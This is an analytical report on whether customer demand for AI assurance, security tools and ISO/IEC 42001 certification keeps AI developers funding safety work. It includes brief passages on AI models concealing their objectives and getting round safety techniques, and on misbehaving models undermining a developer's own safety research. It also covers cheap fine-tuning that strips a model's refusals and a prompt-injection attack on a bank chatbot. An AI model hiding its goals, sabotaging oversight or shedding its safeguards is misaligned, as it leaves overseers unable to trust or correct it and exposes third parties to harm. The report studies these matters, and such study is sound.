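# Does Business Demand for AI Assurance Protect Spending on AI Safety?

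## The claim that customer demand protects AI safety spending

Organisations can ask for evidence that an AI system is safe before they buy it. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts, and a software vendor offers one that runs on another company's language model. The bank will buy it only if the vendor provides test results showing how often the chatbot gives wrong answers or leaks account data, logs of customers' questions and the chatbot's replies, and a certificate from an outside auditor.

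AI assurance is this evidence and the work of producing it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The firm that develops the system, the firm that deploys it or an independent assurance provider can do this work.

Assurance is evidence about safeguards, the measures that make an AI system less likely to cause harm. In the bank's case, these might include a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud, a limit on which records the chatbot can open, and staff who watch for misuse. A vendor may have an impressive certificate even though its filter is weak.

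Product-linked safeguards are those that customers see or require in a product they buy. Frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general models, also do long-horizon alignment research, which aims to make future, more capable AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. One example is studying whether a later model might hide its objectives from the people testing it. A bank choosing a chatbot this year has no reason to ask about that research in its questionnaire.

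The two kinds of work are hard to separate. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) points out that businesses also care about much of what Anthropic studies, such as how to make models follow instructions and why models produce the outputs they do. The practical way to tell the two apart is whether a current sale depends on the work.

If AI companies' sales or funding fell sharply, their managers would consider cutting safety work. The claim is that customer demand creates a commercial floor, a level below which a developer will not reduce safety spending because it would lose more in sales than it saved. Such a floor would protect AI safety in general only if five premises hold.

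1. Customers pay for assurance, or refuse to buy without it.
2. Customers can tell a working safeguard from a paper one.
3. The money or the pressure reaches the developer's own safeguard staff. (The bank pays the vendor, and only the vendor pays the company that trained the model.)
4. The demand survives a downturn.
5. What customers demand covers the risks that matter.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Buyers who cannot judge safeguards will pay for certificates and get only certificates. If the money stops at the vendor, it pays for compliance staff there and does not change the model. Demand that is strong, well informed and able to survive a recession may still be only for protection against leaks of account data.

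### A simple model of the floor

A developer that cares only about profit keeps a piece of assurance as long as

margin × revenue that depends on the assurance > cost of the assurance.

The margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer has revenue of 100, of which 40 comes from customers who would leave without assurance. At a margin of 50%, 20 of profit is at stake. The required assurance, including the safeguards behind it, costs 2, and the developer spends another 3 on long-horizon alignment research. If revenue halves, and the part that depends on assurance halves with it, the profit at stake falls to 10. Dropping the assurance would still save only 2 and lose 10, so the developer keeps it. Cutting the alignment research would save 3 without causing any contract to lapse.

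Cutting the required assurance would be hard to justify in this example. At a 50% margin, the revenue that depends on it would have to fall from 40 to 4 before the assurance, which costs 2, stopped paying for itself. Even if that revenue halved, the margin would have to drop to 10%. Assurance that costs little compared with the sales it makes possible can keep its funding through a very bad year, and this is the best reason to take the claim seriously.

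But customer demand protects only the minimum spending needed to satisfy customers, which may be well below present spending. If a developer spends 2 units of money on safety but could satisfy the same customers with 1, the other 1 brings in no sales and a cost-cutting manager could remove it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the general point that companies will not invest in responsible development past the point where another unit of money earns a better expected return elsewhere, for instance in faster development.

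The floor also protects only what buyers check. In the example, they check at most 2 out of 5, so customer demand does not protect the remaining 3.

The figure of 40 has to count only sales that the developer would lose. A bank may ask for a certificate, hear that none exists, and sign anyway at a discount. The figure also depends on competitors. Customers can move to a rival if one developer weakens a filter, but if every developer does so in the same bad year, they have nowhere better to go and few sales are at risk. Customer demand may therefore protect safety spending much less across the industry than it appears to at one company.

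Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven to analyse a worst case, but call that assumption implausible because the people who run and staff these companies care about what their products do. Some developers have written other aims into their legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Conviction or governance might therefore protect alignment research when money is tight, but customers would have had little to do with it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by the filing and thinks that Anthropic plays down in it how far it would bear real costs for safety.

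### The case that customers reward safety

The economic argument predates AI. As Askell and colleagues summarise the literature on product safety, customers who know how safe a product is, and who prefer safer ones, will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. The maker also risks lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its reputation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a financial reason to invest in safety.

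Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the commercial version of this argument. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn, describing what he called synergies between safety work and models that appeal to companies. The best evidence in the same article comes from an Anthropic customer, the business software company Salesforce. Nick Johnston of Salesforce said that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt that Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure than its competitors. These clients are in the same position as the bank in the opening example, and their pressure did reach a frontier developer through an intermediary.

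It is unclear how much of the revenue depended on it. Kahn also reports that Claude has won business customers largely by performing better than its rivals at tasks they care about, especially coding. When Anthropic's Kate Jensen explained why customers trust Claude, she talked about whether the model does what the user asked, which is a real safety property but also a product feature. A buyer who wants both good code and a secure model will not tell the seller which one decided the purchase, so nobody can get the 40 in the worked example from a sales report.

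*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which customer demand gives an AI provider a reason to invest in safety even though the provider bears none of the cost of accidents. The provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. These firms bear the cost of accidents, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. A safer language model is worth more to them, and the provider captures part of that value when it bargains over the access fee. Competition also helps, because it generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

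A bolder argument is that customer demand also protects long-horizon research. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner argues that what stops a company from deploying very advanced AI "could well be your ability to align" it, because society cares about safety. Solving alignment might then be worth a great deal of money, and customers would come to require the results of today's alignment research. But a developer short of cash has to pay for that research now, before any customer has signed a contract requiring it.

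Insurers could add to the pressure from customers by requiring AI risk management in return for cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes this, using cyber insurance as the model.

### The case for doubt

Much of the economic argument rests on customers knowing how safe a product is, and this is its weakest point. Askell and colleagues observe that customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will find complex machine-learning models just as hard to evaluate. Customers who cannot tell a risky system from a safe one cannot adjust what they pay to reflect the risk. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan when failures are catastrophic or irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that customers who struggle to evaluate safety may put features and performance first.

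Developers may not know either. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. A bank's questionnaire to a developer will not reveal problems that the developer's own tests miss.

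The developer also does not collect the full value of making its AI model safer. In Tsoy's economic model, the developer's safety work benefits every firm that uses the AI, but each firm negotiates its fee separately and pays the developer only part of what it gains. The firms as a group may be willing to pay for more safety than they get, but the market has no way to collect that payment, so the developer may invest too little.

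Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and many AI harms fall on third parties rather than customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim has no contract to cancel. A disaster could also cost more than the company responsible is able to pay, which gives it a reason to underweight the risk. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so its favorable findings on market incentives apply to lower-impact errors such as bad advice.

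Some of the risks that most worry developers arise before any sale. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan quotes the company's warning that misbehaviour by these models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Customers such as banks are not involved in this internal use. Buyers can also want fewer limits than the developer does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, began when the company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose.

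The remaining objection is that developers compete on speed, so one that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom, in which one company trims safety work to move faster and its rivals trim theirs to catch up. Later economic models partly support this argument. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but also that firms sometimes wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments.

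Drug companies also race to bring products to market, but they seldom compromise safety to do so. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of regulation, liability and market forces. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that customer demand alone protects AI safety spending.

Amodei has expressed both hope and doubt about this claim. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made this "even harder". His statements can both be true, because reliability and resistance to misuse help sell Claude, while other safety work takes money and time that Anthropic doesn't recover from customers. The 2 and the 3 in the worked example roughly correspond to these two kinds of safety work.

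### What a downturn would change

In an AI downturn, AI companies' sales or their access to investors' money would shrink. The leading developers had not been through one by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz called a disappointment. Buyers in a downturn would cancel trials, drop overlapping products and press for lower prices. Kahn wrote that in 2025 most businesses would pay more for a slightly more accurate model, but that this could change as the gap between models narrowed. A buyer who switches to a cheaper model may lose some safeguards. However, a bank must still meet its regulator's requirements in a recession, and a vendor competing for fewer contracts may agree to tests it would once have refused. Sellers would have less revenue but still owe large fixed bills. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800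 billion. A company cannot quickly reduce a bill like that, so it would cut what it can change within the year, such as staff and research.

Tsoy's model gives some idea of how safety work would respond to a shrinking market. Total investment never rises. While customer firms do some safety training of their own, the total is proportional to market size raised to the power 1/(1+β), where β measures how fast accidents fall as safety data grows. With β set to 1 for illustration, halving the market cuts the total by about 29%. Customers make the whole cut. The provider's investment holds steady because its value lies in sparing customers work they would otherwise pay for themselves. The provider's spending starts to fall with the market only when the market is so small that customers have stopped their own safety training.

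Buyers in this model set no minimum safety standard, so each firm spends a little more or less on safety as its sales change. The bank in the opening example signs only if its requirement is met, which gives the seller reason to maintain its safety spending until the sale is no longer worth making. Customer demand would therefore protect safety spending much more firmly if real buyers set such requirements than if they merely prefer safer products when they can afford them.

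## What businesses spend on AI security and governance tools

Businesses already buy tools to secure and oversee the AI they use. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells market analysis to both buyers and sellers of technology, expects them to spend $2.835 billion on such tools in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and $4.783 billion in 2027. Most of these buyers are deployers, organisations that use AI models in their own work or products. Much of their money goes to security firms and cloud providers, which may have no part in training the models.

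| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | Tests of a company's own AI applications, and defences while they run |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | Oversight of the AI tools that employees use |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | An inventory of AI systems, with risk checks and records for auditors |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | A checkpoint between applications and AI models |
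| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | Gartner does not itemise this |

Application security protects AI applications such as a bank's chatbot. In an attack called prompt injection, a customer might type a message that the chatbot treats as an instruction from the bank, leading it to reveal someone else's account data. Products in this segment look for such weaknesses before launch and try to block attacks afterwards, according to Check Point's *Gartner® Innovation Insight*.

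Usage control covers the bank's own staff, who may paste a client's file into an outside chatbot. Harmonic Security's *Gartner AI Usage Control Research Points Beyond Basic Discovery* lists finding out which AI tools employees use, seeing what they type, and setting rules by job role as typical features. A gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they call. Lasso Security, which sells one, cites Gartner's view that gateways reduce the risk of unexpected bills and protect private data. Governance platforms come closest to assurance as the bank would understand it, since they collect the evidence regulators and auditors ask for.

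Usage control and gateways account for $684 million, or 47% of the spending that Gartner itemises, and nearly all of it goes on protecting data, controlling access and managing costs. Application security and governance platforms account for the remaining $783 million. Application security also protects data, though some of it stops models from producing harmful material. Spending on misuse filtering and on evidence of how AI systems behave is therefore at most $783 million, plus whatever is in the "other" line, and probably well below that. In *Tech GMs* (2025), a webinar for technology companies, Gartner told sellers that buyers' immediate needs were to discover, see and control AI use, and that demand for protecting private models was further off.

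These sums are small beside what businesses spend on AI itself. Gartner's July 2026 forecast puts spending on AI models and platforms at $64 billion in 2026. Spending on AI security tools equals about 4.4% of that, and spending on governance platforms about 0.4%. These percentages compare separate markets, not parts of one budget, and they exclude AI built into ordinary business software. Based on Gartner's growth rates, the security figure was about 3.9% in 2025, so spending on security tools has been growing a little faster than spending on AI, though both have grown quickly.

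### How far to trust the figures

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million. Gartner's August forecast, six months later, was $275 million, which is 44% lower. Either Gartner became much more pessimistic or it counted fewer products.

A narrower definition is the more likely explanation. The February forecast had spending passing $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of only about 19% a year. In August Gartner expected governance platforms to grow 68% in 2027 alone, and it would probably not have more than tripled the growth rate if it had lost confidence in the market. The label may have changed too. *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026), a news item from the day of the February release, describes the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance".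 Software Strategies Blog's *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026*, by an industry analyst who follows Gartner's subscriber reports, mentions another spending category, AI observability and governance tooling, which is worth $3.9 billion in 2030 and is separate from securing AI. Gartner's August release does not mention the February number, so part of the difference could still be a cut to the forecast.

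To make a market forecast of this kind, analysts decide which products count, estimate what vendors earned from them, and apply a growth rate to each future year. Each step involves judgement. For example, if a company sells a firewall, a gateway and a usage monitor as one package, analysts have to decide how much of the price belongs to AI security. Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026) records that the firm moved $503 million of one vendor's 2025 revenue out of consumer security and into another category, an amount nearly twice the whole governance line.

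Even estimates of past spending get revised. In May 2026, Gartner estimated that businesses and consumers had spent $15.5 billion on AI models in 2025. Two months later, its two categories of AI model totaled $13.0 billion for the same year. Gartner had redrawn its categories in between, which may account for much of the difference.

Other firms' estimates of the AI governance market in 2026 are higher still. New Market Pitch's *What is the real market size of the AI governance market?* estimates $750 million, and 360iResearch's *AI Governance Market by Component, Governance Layers, Organization Size, Deployment, End-Use* estimates $1.28 billion, more than four times Gartner's August figure. MarketsandMarkets' 2026 estimate for the wider AI security market, $3.09 billion, is close to Gartner's $3 billion, but Software Strategies Blog points out that the two firms count different things. Forecasts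 for 2030 range from nearly $8 billion to $16.4 billion.

It seems safe to conclude that businesses spend a few billion dollars a year on tools to secure AI and that this amount is rising fast. The split between segments is much less certain, and an "other" category that Gartner doesn't explain makes up 48% of the 2026 total. The August release also gives only one number per year, with no range or downturn scenario, so we can't tell from it whether the spending would survive a downturn.

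### What a misuse filter costs

Prices are better evidence than forecasts because a buyer can pay them. The large cloud providers sell misuse filtering as a separate service. It detects and blocks requests or outputs that would help someone do harm.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives a rate of $0.15 per 1,000 text units for a content filter, with each unit holding up to 1,000 characters. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* uses the same measure for its equivalent. The rate was $0.38 per 1,000 text records in August 2025, according to a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's help forum replying to Dziaugys (2025), *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* Google Cloud's *Model Armor* screens 2 million tokens a month for free and charges $0.10 for each further million. A token is roughly four characters of English text. OpenAI offers developers its moderation service for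 free.

Suppose the bank's chatbot answers one million customer messages. Each message and each reply is 800 characters, or about 200 tokens, and the filter checks both. The model also processes 800 tokens of instructions and account information with each message, for a total of 1,000 input tokens, and generates 200 output tokens. The model prices below come from AWS, except for Gemini's, which is an introductory rate from Google Cloud that doubles in January 2027.

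| Service | List price | Cost for one million messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Filters** | | |
| OpenAI moderation | Free | $0 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million | $40 |
| Amazon Bedrock content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $300 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $760 |
| **Models** | *Per million tokens read / written* | |
| Qwen3 Next 80B (Alibaba) | $0.15 / $1.20 | $390 |
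| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.22 / $1.32 | $484 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $3 / $15 | $6,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.50 / $33 | $12,100 |

With Claude Sonnet 5, Amazon's filter adds $300, or 5%, to the bank's $6,000 bill. Few managers would risk a scandal or a regulator's attention to save so little. This fits the argument that cheap safeguards can keep their funding through a bad year.

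With Qwen3 Next, the same filter adds 77% to the cost of the model. If the bank also wants Amazon's filter for personal information, at another $200, the filters cost more than the model. A buyer who chose a cheap model to save money therefore has the strongest reason to skip filtering. Filtering can also be easy to drop. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers who rent models through Azure can switch off content filtering with a toggle, and some ways of calling a model have no filtering unless the customer adds it.

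Prices for content filters have fallen steeply. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 text records (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*) and later charged about half that. Amazon cut the price of its content filter by 80% in December 2024 (AWS, 2024, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*). Buyers save less by dropping a cheaper filter, but sellers also have less revenue to improve it. OpenAI earns nothing directly from its moderation service, so it needs another reason to provide it, such as making its models easier to sell. These prices do not show what developers spend on running their own internal filters.

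The paid services also charge by the amount of text they scan, so a provider earns the same $300 whether its filter catches nearly every harmful request or misses half of them, at least until customers notice. The bank would hear complaints if the filter blocked ordinary customers, but a fraudster who got useful help from the chatbot wouldn't complain.

### What investors and the UK government expect

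Security companies have been buying start-ups that protect AI systems, at prices that are high for such a young market. Software Strategies Blog reports that Palo Alto Networks paid $231 million for Koi Security in April 2026 and now uses Koi's technology to protect AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. In September the data-security company Cyera completed its $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security, which manages the credentials that such agents use to log in. Palo Alto Networks paid far more for CyberArk, $25 billion, but CyberArk controls privileged access for people and machines of every kind, so AI can account for only part of that price.

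The two largest deals were therefore about who or what may log in to a system. Companies that defend models more directly have also raised money, including HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September. By March 2026, ten start-ups that secure AI agents had raised a total of $3.6 billion, more than Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in all of 2026.

Investors are funding these products because they expect customers to arrive later. That money can fund good safeguards, but it depends on confidence in AI's growth, which a downturn would damage first. Start-ups without enough paying customers would then have to sell themselves or close. Larger companies may keep selling some of the products as part of bundles. Google already includes Model Armor in several of its subscriptions, and a customer who wants the rest of a bundle saves nothing by dropping the filter, although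 the seller could still stop improving it.

The UK government counts assurance much more broadly than Gartner does. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that more than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market, and that the market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in to produce it). That is roughly $1.3 billion, close to what Gartner's growth rates imply the whole world spent on securing AI in 2025, so the two figures must measure different things. The department thinks the sector could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year. Its forecast depends on barriers to the wider adoption of AI coming down, a condition that would not be met if AI adoption slumped.

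Independent firms, whose evidence a sceptical buyer would trust most, make up a relatively small part of the UK market. The department also says they face many barriers to success.

### What buyers say and what they choose

Palo Alto Networks' *GMs* quotes a Gartner survey in which generative AI was the most common choice for top security budget priority in 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products and so has an interest in the result. The finding is also ambiguous, because a buyer who ranks generative AI first may want protection from it or security tools that use it.

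Organisations are expected to spend much more on security products that use AI than on securing AI systems. Gartner expects them to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026. Software Strategies Blog calculates that about 1% of this will go to securing AI systems. Products with AI built in, such as software that uses it to spot intruders, account for almost 20%.

Gartner has also reported, from a survey of 360 organisations, that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance as those without. This does not show that the platforms work, because organisations that take governance seriously are more likely to buy one and would probably have done better than others even without it.

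Gartner's Arunasree Cheparthi said in July 2026 that spending was shifting to AI providers that could show clear value in "cost, latency, performance and reliability". Reliability overlaps with safety, but her list does not include resistance to misuse.

Companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, is the clearest evidence of how companies choose. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were increasingly adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

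The committees looked closely at three companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they learned. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day and in a system that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer identified it. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had described Qwen as "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

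According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, American government testers found that one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Even good safeguards would not last long in an open-weight model. Bot Mutiny reports, from the chairmen's findings, that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

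Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies habitually "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

That is too strong, at least for Airbnb. The company runs its versions of Qwen on US-based providers' infrastructure, so it does not have to send customers' messages to Alibaba, and it seems to have cared where its data went. A company that wants to summarise support calls cares much less about whether the original model would help a stranger write malware. Buyers like this one protect themselves against harms they would suffer, but not against harms to others.

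Customers who pay a developer nothing also do not fund its safeguards, and they cannot pressure it by threatening to stop paying. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid nothing to a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Such customers could buy a filter from a cloud provider, but the price comparison above shows how much that would reduce their savings.

Three companies are a small sample, and the chairmen chose them to illustrate a danger they were already worried about. The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but this figure measures downloads, not working products. None of the three companies is a bank or a hospital. The evidence shows that large, well-known firms will accept weak misuse safeguards when a model is cheap and suits the task, but not how common this is among regulated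 buyers.

Buyers' standards could also rise. An article in Just Security proposes that the US government publish tests for AI models, and predicts that cloud providers and large companies would adopt them first because their customers and auditors would ask about them. It cites as a precedent a set of federal guidelines for protecting sensitive information, which began as voluntary advice and are now a condition of defence contracts. However, the government was the decisive buyer in that case.

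### How much of the demand rests on regulation

Gartner attributes the demand for governance platforms mainly to new laws. In February it predicted that by 2030 AI regulation would extend to 75% of the world's economies and drive $1 billion in compliance spending, about the same amount as it forecast for AI governance as a whole. But companies buy usage control tools to prevent leaks, and gateways partly to control costs, which could make gateways easier to sell in a downturn.

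A change to EU law in 2026 partly tested this dependence. The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" AI systems. These include a bank's system for deciding who gets a loan, but probably not a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. The main duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment a few days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of products such as medical devices.

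A bank that was about to buy a governance platform to meet the August deadline could now wait sixteen months, so sales should suffer if regulation is the main reason to buy. Gartner's forecast from late August shows little sign of this. It projects that the governance platform segment will grow 77% in 2026, slightly less than the other named segments, and 68% in 2027, in line with the market. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's September update kept the forecast for securing AI as a whole on the same path.

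Gartner's forecast is weak evidence that demand would hold up without the law. Its analysts were predicting sales rather than reporting them, and may have done most of their work before the amendment took effect. The new deadline also falls at the end of 2027, so we would expect strong growth that year even if companies had only postponed their purchases. Sales figures for the second half of 2026 will be more informative.

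The postponement would have a limited direct effect on total spending. Governance platforms make up just under 10% of Gartner's figure for securing AI in 2026. If half of that spending depended on the EU's original dates, which is only a guess, the postponement would put less than 5% of the market at risk. But the spending at risk covers inventories, risk assessments and evidence for auditors, while spending on preventing leaks and securing logins would continue. Legal deadlines can also change, and legislators moved this one while spending on AI was still booming.

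## ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A bank that cannot judge a chatbot for itself can ask the vendor for a certificate from an outside auditor. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among its holders.

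ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs a process, not how well a product performs. As Bologa points out, the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude.

### What the standard requires

A company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. It must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as the quality of training data, the information given to users and relations with suppliers. The company decides which controls it needs to address its risks and explains its choices in a statement of applicability.

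*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) uses a lending example to show how these parts connect. The lender's policy adopts the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of another's. Its objective is to avoid discrimination in credit decisions, and its risk assessment identifies gender discrimination as a threat. The lender treats that risk by reweighting the data, and its control is to regularly measure the ratio between the two approval rates. If the ratio is 0.65, the lender can trace the failure through each of these steps and has to record a corrective action.

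The 0.80 in this example comes from the lender's own policy. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for how a model behaves, whether in lending or in refusing to help with fraud. According to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical machines, the standard neither assigns technical security levels to a system's parts nor certifies that a deployed system is safe or secure. A vendor whose misuse filter misses half of all harmful requests could therefore pass if it had assessed the risk, judged it acceptable and kept the records. An auditor might object to careless reasoning but could not cite a required catch rate.

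Other methods do examine individual systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which assessors use to examine a single system's technical properties step by step. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a guide from the firm's Swiss certification business, describes "technical model validation" as a separate service. This service tests whether a model is robust, fair and secure, which is closer to what the bank wants to know.

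### How a company gets its certificate

ISO writes the standard but does not inspect anyone. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and the company seeking the certificate pays them.

According to KPMG, the company first defines the scope (the AI systems, services, offices and business units the certificate will cover) and then completes its risk assessment. In the stage 1 audit, the auditors check the company's documents for gaps against the standard. In stage 2, they interview staff, check that the controls operate in the company's technical systems, and review its monitoring and internal audits. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page from another audit firm, Sensiba, adds that the company must fix any major failure before it gets the certificate.

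Stage 2 gives the certificate some value as evidence about safeguards. If a vendor's policy describes a filter that its engineers never installed, a competent auditor should notice. The auditor is much less likely to learn how well an installed filter works, because the standard doesn't require anyone to attack it.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors check selected controls in a surveillance audit each year, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew. The yearly audits give the certificate an advantage over a single test before a sale, because the vendor has to keep its process going.

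A certificate that LL-C (2026), a certification body, issued to the Danish company Auditdata shows what a buyer receives. The auditors finished their site visit on April 2, 2026, and a week later they decided to grant the certificate, which runs until April 8, 2029. It covers the company's use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, and in consulting and internal processes. Auditdata may put the certificate on its website, but the certificate carries a disclaimer that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services." A customer who saw only the name of the standard could easily mistake the certificate for a judgement on the AI in the company's products.

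A certificate's scope can be narrow. SGS's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025) announces a certificate for two offices, in Gurugram and Noida. Bologa reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an online glossary entry, IBM's certificate covers its Granite models, which is a narrower scope than people assume.

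Bologa names the certificate for OpenAI and Anthropic but not its scope. If a developer's certificate covered only the service it sells to businesses, its auditors would have no reason to examine how it uses its own models to write code and train their successors. Anthropic warned investors about that kind of internal use. A bank that wants to know whether a certificate covers the people who train the model has to read the scope and the statement of applicability, because the logo on a sales page shows neither.

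The bank also has to check which company holds the certificate. Its chatbot vendor can be certified while renting a model from a developer that is not. ISO/IEC 42001's supplier controls should lead the vendor to ask the developer some questions, but the standard does not require the vendor to buy only from certified companies.

### Who checks the auditors

Anyone could set up a business selling certificates, so buyers need a reason to trust the certifier, which accreditation is meant to provide. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States assess certification bodies. DQS, a German certifier, reports that ANAB looked at its competence, its impartiality and the consistency of its audits. According to TRECCERT, which certifies individual professionals, the accreditation bodies recognise each other's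 work through Global ACI, an international association that took over this role from two older organisations in January 2026.

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard certifiers already had to follow, because an auditor who can inspect a factory's quality records may know nothing about training data. Accreditation bodies can use the new standard as criteria for accrediting certifiers.

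AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, a personal reference site, dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025, six months before the specific rules for its auditors existed, and judges that certification became credible only in the second half of that year. That is a little harsh on the earlier certificates, since general rules for auditors already applied, and auditors can revisit the first audit under the newer rules during yearly surveillance.

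Accreditation has since grown quickly. By March 2026, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch bodies. BSI has described the market for AI certification as "becoming crowded". Competition among certifiers should keep fees down, but it also lets a company shop around for a lenient auditor, and accreditation bodies would have to catch such auditors.

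### How many companies hold one

The ISO Survey is the main count of management-system certificates. The 2024 edition, which GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* reproduces, does not list ISO/IEC 42001. The 2025 edition is the first to cover it. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, an announcement from October 2026, reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all the standards surveyed. The three largest standards, for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, account for 2.95 million of these. The announcement's headline figures do not include ISO/IEC 42001.

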